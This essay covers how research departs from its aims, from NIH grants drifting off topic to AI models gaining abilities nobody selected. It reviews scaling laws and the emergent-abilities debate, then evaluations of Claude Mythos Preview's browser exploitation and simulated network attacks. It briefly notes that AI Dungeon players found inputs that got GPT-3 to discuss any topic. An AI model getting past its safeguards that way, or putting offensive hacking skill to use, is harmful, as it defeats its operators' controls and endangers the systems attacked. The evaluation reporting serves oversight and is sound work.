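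The measure also misses surprises that fall within a project's stated topic. If an influenza project accidentally produced a more contagious strain, the resulting paper would still belong under Influenza, and the project would count as on target. For anyone worried about dangerous results, this is a more serious weakness than the overcounting.

Finally, the categories depend on how grants are worded. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed NIH grants through 2025, when the agency told its staff to have "DEI language" (on diversity, equity and inclusion) removed from awards that did not support such activities. Among projects in the minority health research category that NIH continued to fund, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries kept the category, compared with 15.7% of those whose new summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population. Reviewers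 examined a random sample of 50 projects that had lost the category and judged that 42 had met its definition the year before. Xie and colleagues say that the edited record cannot show whether the research itself changed. The grants that Aslan and colleagues studied predate these edits. But applying their method to the edited summaries would make a paper that named the population look like a departure, even if the scientists had done what they first proposed.

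### Which grants strayed

Grants for narrowly defined topics departed from their aims more often, the opposite of what we would expect if planning kept research on course. About 13% of the grants in the sample answered a "request for applications", in which NIH sets aside money for a topic it has chosen. Their papers were about four percentage points more likely to have a new category, after Aslan and colleagues adjusted for grant size, funding institute and several other factors. Papers from NIH's standard grants, which mostly fund projects that scientists propose themselves, were about six points less likely to have one.

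Applied research kept slightly closer to its aims. In disease-oriented grants, the average share of new categories was three to four percentage points lower. In clinical grants, the share was one to two points lower, but papers were two to three points more likely to have at least one new category.

Each additional year between the start of a grant and a paper also raised the chance of a new category by almost one percentage point. Li and Yan (2019), in *Are NIH-funded publications fulfilling the proposed research?*, compared keywords instead of categories and also found that grants and papers matched less well the more time passed between them.

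These are correlations, and Aslan and colleagues do not claim to know what causes them. Targeted grants may stray because applicants adapt their proposals to the call more than they adapt their research. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that it takes a lot of money to move scientists even slightly away from their usual topics. *Evolution of public funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Thijs and colleagues, 2023) compared the descriptions of EU-funded health projects with the resulting papers. As the EU's priorities changed, the descriptions shifted markedly towards diagnosis, public health and health systems. The papers shifted less, and basic biomedical research remained central to them.

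None of this would help a reviewer much in judging a particular proposal. Together, all the factors that Aslan and colleagues included, such as the grant's type, size and starting year, account for less than 6% of the variation in whether a paper has a new category.

### From grants to drugs

A paper in a new category may lead to nothing, so Sampat had earlier traced grants through to marketed drugs. Mark McKenna described the work in a 2015 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Sampat compared each NIH institute's disease area with the subjects of the papers it funded, the patents that cited those papers, and the drugs those patents protect. Between 50% and 60% of the papers were outside the institute's main disease area, and nearly 50% of the drugs could be traced to a grant in a different disease area.

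*Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) found that half of the company patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

These figures include planned advances. A company that reads a paper on cancer and patents a heart drug usually knows what it is looking for, even though the drug is outside the aim of the original grant. Sampat's figures for drugs based on NIH researchers' own patents come closer to measuring unplanned advances. About 30% of these drugs were traced to grants for basic research that did not target a disease. Of those traced to a grant for a particular disease, 23% were first approved for a different disease area. Some of these approvals may reflect a deliberate change of plan.

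McKenna raises another doubt that applies to all studies of this kind. Some applicants may have sent their proposals to a particular institute because it had funding. In that case the stated aim was never quite the real one, and the applicants had already departed from it before the grant began.

In *Basic Blue Skies Research in the UK*, scientists admitted proposing safe, fundable projects and then spending the money on more innovative work.

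### Why researchers change direction

Scientists can distinguish surprises from changes of plan, which counting categories cannot do. Coburn's *Why researchers change direction* reports on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers in several countries. Almost all mentioned serendipity, and several said failed experiments were an important source of it. One described collaborations as "where a lot of the magic happens", because people meet by chance and share data and expertise.

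Other changes happened for reasons unrelated to discovery. Several interviewees mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions moved them to COVID research. Some work on diseases of poorer countries could not change course easily, because laboratories lacked capacity or had trouble getting reagents. Funders also affected how freely researchers could change course. One researcher compared some funders to trains, which can only reach the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Coburn's 21 interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, but they do show that research can depart from its aim through deliberate decisions as well as unplanned findings.

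Scientists also have reason to stay near what they know. Hill, Yin and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work falls steeply as researchers move further from their own earlier work. This is compatible with Aslan and colleagues' finding that research often strays from its stated aim, because a scientist can leave the subject of a grant and still work on something familiar.

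Published papers tend not to show that their aims changed. *From ideas to studies*, a guide to choosing research questions, quotes the chemist George Whitesides, who wrote that a finished paper's objectives often differ from those that justified starting the work: "Much of good science is opportunistic and revisionist." The guide adds that aims change most in research that tries to explain something. Researchers who test a treatment in practice have more reason to keep to a protocol fixed in advance, so their proposals should more closely match what they later report.

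### What a reviewer can learn from a proposal

A reviewer who sees only the proposal can usually predict the general area of the results, but should expect most of the papers to touch on something outside the grant's listed subjects and has little basis for predicting what. Any rule that applies only because of a declared aim has the same limitation. We cannot tell from NIH's categories how often the extra results are dangerous.

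One remedy is to review the work again when it changes. In 1962 Congressman Lawrence Fountain complained that NIH gave scientists "unlimited freedom to change an approved research project", and argued that the agency should have to approve such changes. NIH tightened its rules after Congress cut the agency's budget in 1964, and scientists have complained about the paperwork ever since.

Holding scientists to their plans may also harm their research. Sampat describes a comparison between NIH grantees and similar scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation that lets scientists change course. The Hughes scientists produced more novel and highly cited papers, but also more flops. They also had longer funding and more detailed feedback, so freedom to change course may explain only part of the difference.

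Fountain's approach works best when someone decides to change direction. An institution that moves its malaria researchers onto COVID could ask for permission first. The approach is less useful for unexpected discoveries. *Basic Blue Skies Research in the UK* describes a scientist who set out to study the role of smooth muscle cells in hardened arteries and found that the cells behaved very much like bone cells. The team had that result before anyone could have asked for permission.

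## How training produces abilities nobody selected

In pretraining, an AI company trains a model to score well at predicting text, without specifying a subject for it to learn. The company can often forecast that score closely before training a larger model. But the score is an average over all kinds of text, so the company can tell very little from it about which tasks the new model will be able to do.

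### Why predicting text teaches other skills

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pretraining raises the probability the model gives to each correct next token. Suppose a web page contains "417 + 268 =" followed by 685. A model that has learned only which digits are common will spread its probability over many answers, while a model that can add will put almost all of it on 685. Training therefore favours any adjustment that improves the model's addition, although the developer never asked for arithmetic.

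Many other skills help in the same way. A model that can translate is better at predicting the French half of a bilingual page, and one that can spot programming mistakes is better at predicting the corrected code that follows a bug report. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that internet text records the products of human thought, such as political argument and mathematical reasoning. A model that gets better at predicting the text also gets better at modelling those products. Researchers proposed the transformer, the network design behind practically all of today's language models, in 2017 for the narrower purpose of machine translation, and Kearns calls the growth that followed unforeseen.

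Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view of current systems in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He writes that the techniques used in AI mostly harness what comes out of training a predictor, although from afar they may look like a collection aimed at specific capabilities.

Developers influence which abilities a model gains through the text they choose. A company that adds a lot of code is plainly trying to make the model better at programming. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview suggests that some skill at breaking into programs may come with that improvement.

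### What a scaling law predicts

Developers measure prediction error as "loss". They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in a text it has not trained on, then average the results. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At 80%, the loss would be 0.22.

A scaling law relates loss to the resources used in training. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the usual form as

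*L*(*C*) = *α* × *C*⁻ᵝ

Here *C* is a training input such as the amount of computing, and *L* is the reducible loss, the part above a floor that no model can get below because text is never fully predictable. Developers estimate the constants *α* and *β* by fitting the formula to small training runs. If *β* is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the reducible loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89. A developer whose three small runs gave reducible losses of 2.00, 1.78 and 1.59, each with ten times the computing of the last, would expect about 1.26 from a run with a hundred times the computing of the third.

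Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves have held across a more than ten-million-fold range. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that the curves make it much less risky to spend heavily on a large model, because the company knows roughly how much general improvement it is buying.

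The law cannot predict a particular skill because any one skill accounts for only a tiny part of the average loss. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a new model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% where the old one gave it 10%. The new model has learned to add, but this lowers its average loss by only about 0.0002. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where the temperature on one day is harder to predict than the average for a season.

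It is hard to infer a model's abilities from its loss alone, as OpenAI's recent figures show. On a fixed set of text, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Nothing in the formula for loss links 0.76 to mathematics. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, as remarking that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. His claim is sweeping, but OpenAI's curve gives no reason to doubt it.

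Even loss can be hard to forecast by date. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This may still fit the scaling law, which relates loss to computing under a given training method. If a company finds a better method or starts spending faster, loss will fall sooner than forecast. Part of the acceleration could also be an artefact of OpenAI's small set of test text.

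### What reinforcement learning carries over

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

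Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated the effect for models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad index of capabilities from the research group Epoch AI still rose 52% as fast as the overall trend for the best such models, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

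Developers choose the tasks used in reinforcement learning but not all of its effects, because training on one kind of problem changes how a model approaches others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not its performance on every task.

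One large side effect was on BoxNet, a reasoning task that was not in the training. Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. If every problem had been equally hard, the original model's 3.8% chance per attempt would almost certainly have been enough to solve all of them in 1,024 attempts. So it must have had close to no chance on most of the problems, and training on mathematics brought some of these within reach.

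Cheng and colleagues explain such effects by treating the model as if it first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training on mathematics makes the strategies that work there more likely, and the change spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. Performance on a new task improves if the task needs one of the favoured strategies and worsens if it needs one that training has suppressed. Across 240 questions, the trained Qwen model did concentrate on fewer strategies, averaging 2.66 per question, down from 3.24 before training.

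The trained model also used strategies that looked new. In 12.7% of its responses, it took an approach that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming question, 11 of its 16 responses used a fast search method that none of the original model's 16 had used. But 16 responses are too few to show that the original model never used a strategy. If it used one 2% of the time, a sample of 16 would miss it about 72% of the time. Testers who draw many more responses could find a rare strategy before training makes it common.

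Other experiments found conflicting side effects. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning on mathematics helped models solve puzzles but often made them worse at programming. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reported that small Qwen models kept or slightly improved their programming scores after the same kind of training. Most researchers could not have noticed effects outside mathematics and programming. According to *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), the vast majority of work on reinforcement learning for reasoning trains and tests models only on mathematics and code.

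These experiments used far smaller models and much less training than the leading companies use. They make it plausible that Mythos Preview's hacking ability was a by-product of work on code and reasoning, as Anthropic says, but they can't confirm this. They do show that a developer who trains a model on one subject should expect changes in others, and may not be able to predict whether those changes will make the model better or worse.

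### Abilities that appear with the right prompt

Some abilities depend on how people ask. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues found that this beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations, which had roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Someone who tested the technique only on small models would have missed its benefit in larger ones. Similarly, fine-tuning models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion.

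People can also discover a prompt that reveals an ability long after training ends. GPT-3 dates from 2020, but Wei and colleagues credit a 2022 paper with showing that it could reason step by step without worked examples. Ganguli and colleagues describe a less welcome case, in which players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. The researchers warn that a model's creators may be unaware of most of its capabilities even after training.

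Further training after pretraining can bring out a model's latent abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which this post-training led models trained with similar amounts of computing to perform very differently. The amount of computing used in pretraining is therefore only a rough guide to what a model can do.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

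If every skill improved as smoothly as loss does, developers could predict how well larger models would perform by extending the curve for each skill. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues highlighted several skills that did not seem to improve smoothly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the version with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. Another example came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which guessing gives a score of 25%. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

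Later that year Wei and colleagues named such cases "emergent abilities" and collected dozens of them. One involved a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it even at full size, and its developers suspected a problem with the model's design. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design and 540 billion parameters, later passed the test, so a larger model was enough to overcome the failure.

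Wei and colleagues also saw a possible flaw in their evidence. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer, which could hide steady progress. They checked six of the tasks and found that small models were already assigning more probability to the right answers while their test scores stayed near chance. These probabilities still didn't let them predict when the scores would rise.

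In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this doubt into a general objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of getting all *n* tokens of an answer right is *p*ⁿ. As *p* rises smoothly, *p*ⁿ stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Schaeffer and his colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published curves.

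For a task that needs ten correct steps, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Expected passes in a test of 50 such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 0.3 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 5.4 |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 17.4 |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 29.9 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 45.2 |

If a task requires ten correct steps in a row, raising the accuracy of each step from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the chance of full success from about 11% to about 60%. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 is also a real improvement, but a tester with 50 such tasks would probably see no passes at either level.

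Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, the jump became a smooth slope. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two strict scoring rules. They also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure.

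This is strong evidence that many of the jumps came from the scoring, but the jumps can still matter. Boaz Barak points out in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) that many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, need several things to go right in sequence, and one mistake can ruin the result. Someone who wants to break into a computer gets little from an attack that fails at its ninth step. All-or-nothing scoring is the right measure of what that person can do, and by that measure the ability does arrive quickly.

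A separate objection is that some jumps remain when scoring gives partial credit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tracked models' performance on MMLU and a similar Chinese test during training. Performance began to improve once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice, or the squared error of the model's probabilities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed suddenly and together in very small models.

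Zhao and colleagues offer another explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained small models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets things such as the model's starting weights. The results fell into two clusters, with some runs learning a skill such as adding longer numbers and others failing to, and the clusters remained under a continuous measure of performance. Larger models may be more likely to land in the successful cluster, which would look like a sudden jump in ability to anyone who trains only one model of each size. If this also happens in frontier models, a company could train two models the same way except for the seed and get different abilities, though few companies would pay for a second run to check.

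*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, describes an analysis of 1,186 models on six common benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks had the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues described. But each benchmark combines many questions of different difficulty, and averaging over them could hide a jump in a single skill.

By 2026 the two sides had moved closer together. Careful scoring removes some but not all of the irregularity, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what researchers can learn from small training runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats a claim of emergence as stronger if it holds across different measures, prompts and subsets of the data, and if someone can identify a mechanism inside the model. Few of the cases from 2022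 have passed all of those checks.

### Forecasting a particular ability

Developers would like to predict test scores as well as loss. The average score over many tests is easier to predict than the score on a single test. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) presents a law that predicts the average score from loss, and leaves predicting scores on individual tests to future work.

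Scores on individual tests are much less predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that scores closely followed a simple linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. Across 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, a law that predicted test scores directly from training compute worked well on several of twelve popular benchmarks. The two findings are compatible, because experiments that vary only the scale are easier to predict than a mixture of experiments run by other people. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that a given loss corresponds to a given level of capability as long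 as the pretraining data stay the same. Companies change their data between models, so they can't rely on this correspondence to predict what a new model will be able to do.

Hu and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network. It uses a model's test scores from the first 20% of training, together with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, to predict the scores for the rest of the run. On 66 tests, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped (logistic) formula, even though the formula had the true future loss as an input. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, since the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

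An error of two points sounds tiny, but scores on many of these tests did not vary much to begin with. The fairer comparison is with always guessing the average score from earlier runs. These are average errors in percentage points:

| Test | Guessing the average | Logistic formula | Hu and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
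| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The network predicts performance very well on HellaSwag but only modestly better than guessing on BoolQ. On MMLU, which covers the widest range of subjects, the logistic formula hardly improves on a guess. When Hu and colleagues tested the formula on unfamiliar model families with different data, sizes and designs, its error was about four times as large as on repeats of familiar training runs.

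The largest model in these tests had 12 billion parameters, and the predictions covered only pretraining. Nobody in this line of work has published comparable error rates for a frontier model after reinforcement learning. The network can predict results on tests it has never seen, but only after somebody has run the test on the new model during the first part of its training. It cannot propose a test that nobody has thought of.

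### When nobody draws the curve

Suppose a company's successive models complete each step of a ten-step attack with probability 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. An overseer who follows only the training loss sees steady improvement and learns nothing about attacks. An overseer who runs the full attack 50 times on each model, scoring each attempt as pass or fail, sees about zero, one, five and then thirty successes, and might reasonably dismiss the first three results. An overseer who scores each step separately could extrapolate from the first three models and expect the fourth to complete each step with probability of about 0.90, which implies a 35% chance of completing the whole attack. The actual chance is about 60%, but the forecast would be high enough to prompt preparation.

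To be in the third position, the overseer must have thought of the attack, built a test that gives partial credit, and run it on several earlier models with comparable prompts and tools. For an unplanned advance, nobody will have done all of this unless they had another reason to measure the skill, as AISI did with hacking.

A smooth curve of improvement is much easier to find after an ability has surprised people. Schaeffer and colleagues found theirs by rescoring the answers of models that were already public, once everyone knew that arithmetic was the skill to examine. Anyone can do the same after the next surprise, and the advance will then look predictable. A regulator who asks whether an ability could have been forecast will therefore often be told that it could. It is more useful to ask whether anybody had a reason to try to forecast it.

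Hu and colleagues' work suggests storing the loss on every token as an easy precaution. Developers already compute these values before averaging them, so keeping them takes little extra effort. A company that did so could later check whether its models had been improving unusually fast on, for example, text about software flaws, even if it had no test for hacking at the time. However, Hu and colleagues used the values to predict scores on existing tests, and nobody has yet shown that they would give warning of an ability that has no test.

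## The documented cases in machine learning

Developers had been looking for several of the abilities now well known as machine-learning surprises. They were surprised by how well the ability worked, how little training it needed, or where in the model it appeared. Judging a case means comparing what the developers wanted with what they got, and the evidence for what they wanted varies a lot. Research papers usually state an aim, but researchers write them after seeing the results. For recent commercial models, outsiders often have only the company's account of what it intended.

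### Language models from 2017 to 2020

In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Józefowicz and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without telling it which reviews were favourable. They reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* that one of the network's 4,096 internal units nevertheless tracked whether a review was favourable. That unit alone could sort film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together.

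The three researchers who found the "sentiment neuron" wrote that they were trying to get a network to learn a representation of sentiment, though the neuron is often cited as an example of an ability that nobody asked for. They also wrote that they had chosen text similar to the task they cared about. They were surprised that a single unit captured nearly all of the sentiment information.

The transformer also dates from 2017. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google built it for translation. *Attention Is All You Need* reported that it beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The team also tried it on grammatical parsing and planned to extend it to images, audio and video, so they expected it to be useful beyond translation, though probably not on anything like the scale that followed.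 Other teams, with their own aims, later used the design to build chatbots and coding assistants. The transformer is therefore a good example of a method that outgrew its first purpose, but a weak example of an ability its makers weren't aiming for.

The ability of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to translate French is a much better example. Its developers had removed non-English web pages from the training text. They later found about 10 megabytes of French left in roughly 40 gigabytes, or one part in 4,000. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 BLEU when translating French into English. That was far below the 33.5 of the best system trained without paired translations, but it beat several earlier systems of that kind. Radford, Wu and colleagues wrote in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that the result surprised them.

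The filtering is better evidence than a statement would be that the developers didn't intend the result, because it should have prevented that result. The case is still an imperfect example of an unplanned advance. The developers didn't plan for the model to learn French, but they did want it to do many tasks without being trained on any of them, and they chose to test it on translation.

GPT-3 followed in 2020 and became known for learning from examples in the prompt. A user shows the model a few solved problems and then a new one, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. Pretraining rewards predicting text and doesn't directly reward this ability, but OpenAI built a very large model in the hope of getting more of it. Brown, Mann and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that they trained GPT-3 partly to test whether this kind of learning,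 which had been weak in GPT-2, would get stronger with scale. They found that it did. On a trivia test, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly without examples and 71.2% with them.

### New prompts and a forgotten experiment

Researchers also found chain-of-thought prompting by looking for it. Others had already trained models to write out their reasoning. Jason Wei, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google wanted the same benefit without the extra training, as they explain in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). When they gave Google's PaLM eight worked examples, its success rate on school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%.

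Later that year, Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples weren't always necessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a GPT-3 family model's accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. OpenAI had already released that model, and the researchers didn't retrain it.

Both teams found what they were looking for, so the discoveries were unplanned advances only for the people who had trained the models. They had released systems that could solve many more problems than their usual tests showed, and outsiders discovered this by using a sentence of ordinary English. Because only the prompt changed, there is unusually good evidence that the models had the ability before anyone found it.

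Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident while training small networks on arithmetic tables with some entries missing. In one experiment described in *Grokking* (2022), the network memorised the entries it had seen within about 1,000 training steps but did badly on the missing ones. Most researchers would have stopped training at that point, but after close to a million steps the network was getting the missing entries right as well. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards later told *MIT Technology Review* that they had meant to run some experiments for hours but had left them running for days.

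The researchers wanted the network to learn arithmetic, much as Goodyear was already trying to improve rubber when he made his accidental discovery at a hot stove. But they weren't looking for the delay they found. A network that seems to have finished learning, and only by rote, can later work out the rule if training continues. This is a problem for anyone who tests a model once and assumes that more training of the same kind will change little. However, the networks were tiny, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

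### An ability that Anthropic set out to build

In late September 2025, six months before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it had deliberately made better at computer security. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small research team worked on three skills: finding flaws in code, fixing them, and testing for weaknesses in simulated systems. The team chose these skills because defenders need them, and avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation (turning a flaw into a working attack).

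Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the problems in Cybench, a collection of security puzzles, with ten attempts at each. Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, had solved 35.9%. On a test that includes searching real software for unknown flaws, Sonnet 4.5 found such flaws in 5% of the projects on a single attempt, compared with about 2% for Sonnet 4.

The evidence of intent in this case is about as good as a company can give without opening its records. Anthropic named the skills, assigned people to them, and reported results on tests that outsiders had written. The team's effect is harder to judge because Anthropic didn't publish scores for a version of Sonnet 4.5 trained without the team's work. Anthropic also noted that Claude's security skills tend to improve as the model improves generally, so some of the gain would probably have happened anyway.

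Anthropic also wrote that Claude's earlier ability to find and exploit flaws had been a by-product of building useful assistants. After noticing the ability, the company decided that part of it was valuable and trained for that part. OpenAI had done the same with programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues report in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that GPT-3 could write simple programs although nobody had explicitly trained it to. OpenAI then trained a model called Codex on code, and it solved 28.8% of a new set of programming problems, of which GPT-3 solved none. Mythos Preview is hard to classify because an ability can be unplanned in one model and trained for deliberately in the next.

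### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

The largest measured change was in exploitation, which means turning software flaws into working attacks. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in part of the Firefox browser. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for Mythos Preview, describes the repeated test as 250 attempts, which would make the success rate about 72%.

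The test was easier than attacking a real browser, because Anthropic had left out some of Firefox's defences. Nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed, so the results are better evidence that Mythos Preview can exploit certain flaws reliably than that it can exploit many different ones. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models.

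Anthropic also runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects and grades the worst failure they can cause on a scale from one to five, where five is complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten targets.

Anthropic could see the change because it already had these tests and an older model's scores to compare with. The first signs came during training and suggested only that the model would be very capable in general. Staff worried that it might damage the company's own systems, so they held a 24-hour review of its behaviour before letting employees use it widely. An early version went into internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement.

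By then most of the security tests were too easy for the model. Anthropic gave it 35 Cybench puzzles, and it solved every one on all ten attempts. Staff then turned to looking for unknown flaws in real software. Because of what they found, Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, although its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of safety rules, had not required this.

The British government tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with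 16 for Opus 4.6.

AISI points out that the simulated network had no defenders watching it and that the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so the results don't show that it could break into a well-defended system. The figures may also understate the model's ability against the systems it could attack, since it was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

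In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, this version finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no earlier model had finished, in three of ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies it as the version that Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April. If so, the first published government results described a weaker model than the one already in use.

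### How large the jump was

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Seven months is a big lead in this field, but anyone who had extended the trend would have expected a model this good by around the end of 2026.

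Two of the benchmarks appeared only after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the company is unlikely to have trained it on those exact tests. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the first, Mythos Preview took full control of the target for 21 of 41 known browser flaws. No other model did so with the same surrounding software, although one other model did so twice with a private set-up. On the second, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran its own models on both tests, although the academics who built the first one checked the results.

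The evidence for a jump in the ability to find flaws is weaker. Epoch AI counted serious flaws reported by 21 organisations and found that April's total was 142% above the 2025 baseline and May's was 262% above it. But Anthropic had just offered its partners and others up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones for the same money. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than the tools the maintainers already had. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantage in this work is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

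Anthropic's own scores show a similar difference. On a test of reproducing known flaws from a description, the score rose from 67% for Opus 4.6 to 83% for Mythos Preview, a solid improvement but much smaller than the increase from two successes to 181.

### Whether Anthropic trained for it

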